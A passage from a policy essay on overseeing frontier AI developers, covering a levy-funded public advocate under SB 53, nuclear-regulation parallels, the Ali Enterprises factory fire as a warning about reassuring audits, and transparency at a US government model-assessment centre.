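The money could come from a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue, which would raise at least $500,000 a year from any company large enough to fall under SB 53's strictest rules. The larger developers would pay much more, enough for the advocate to employ a few specialists.

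Opponents of AI could use such a system to cause delay, as opponents of nuclear power did at Seabrook, where a finished reactor stood idle during the dispute. The annual review should therefore not stop a release by itself; only the regulator should be able to do that, after finding a serious danger. This limit would somewhat weaken the advocate, but the developer would still have to respond to it, as Pacific Gas and Electric must respond to Diablo Canyon's safety committee.

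California pays its intervenors only after a decision, which discourages weak objections but shuts out groups that cannot wait for the money. An advance to pay for a group's first expert would help such groups. A permanent advocate could grow too friendly with the developers it sees every year, so other groups would need to keep their right to object.

### When an audit reassures the wrong people

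In August 2012 auditors certified that the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met an international standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors and barred windows. The certificate was arguably worse than none, because it gave foreign buyers a reason not to inspect the factory themselves.

AI audits could fail in the same way. A company can pass a narrow test of one model and let customers believe that someone has checked everything. Publishing the level of assurance, the date of the audit and a list of what the auditors did not see would make this harder.

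Public bodies can create the same false confidence. The small US government centre that assesses new models has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent leader, and has staff who report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In September critics complained that federal agencies had revealed very little about how they test frontier models, and the agencies now face a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The plaintiffs may have trouble getting what companies submitted voluntarily, because the 1992 ruling that protected the nuclear industry's confidential reports could also protect AI companies' submissions. A law requiring developers to submit this information would weaken that defence, but Congress would still need to specify which parts the public may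 read.
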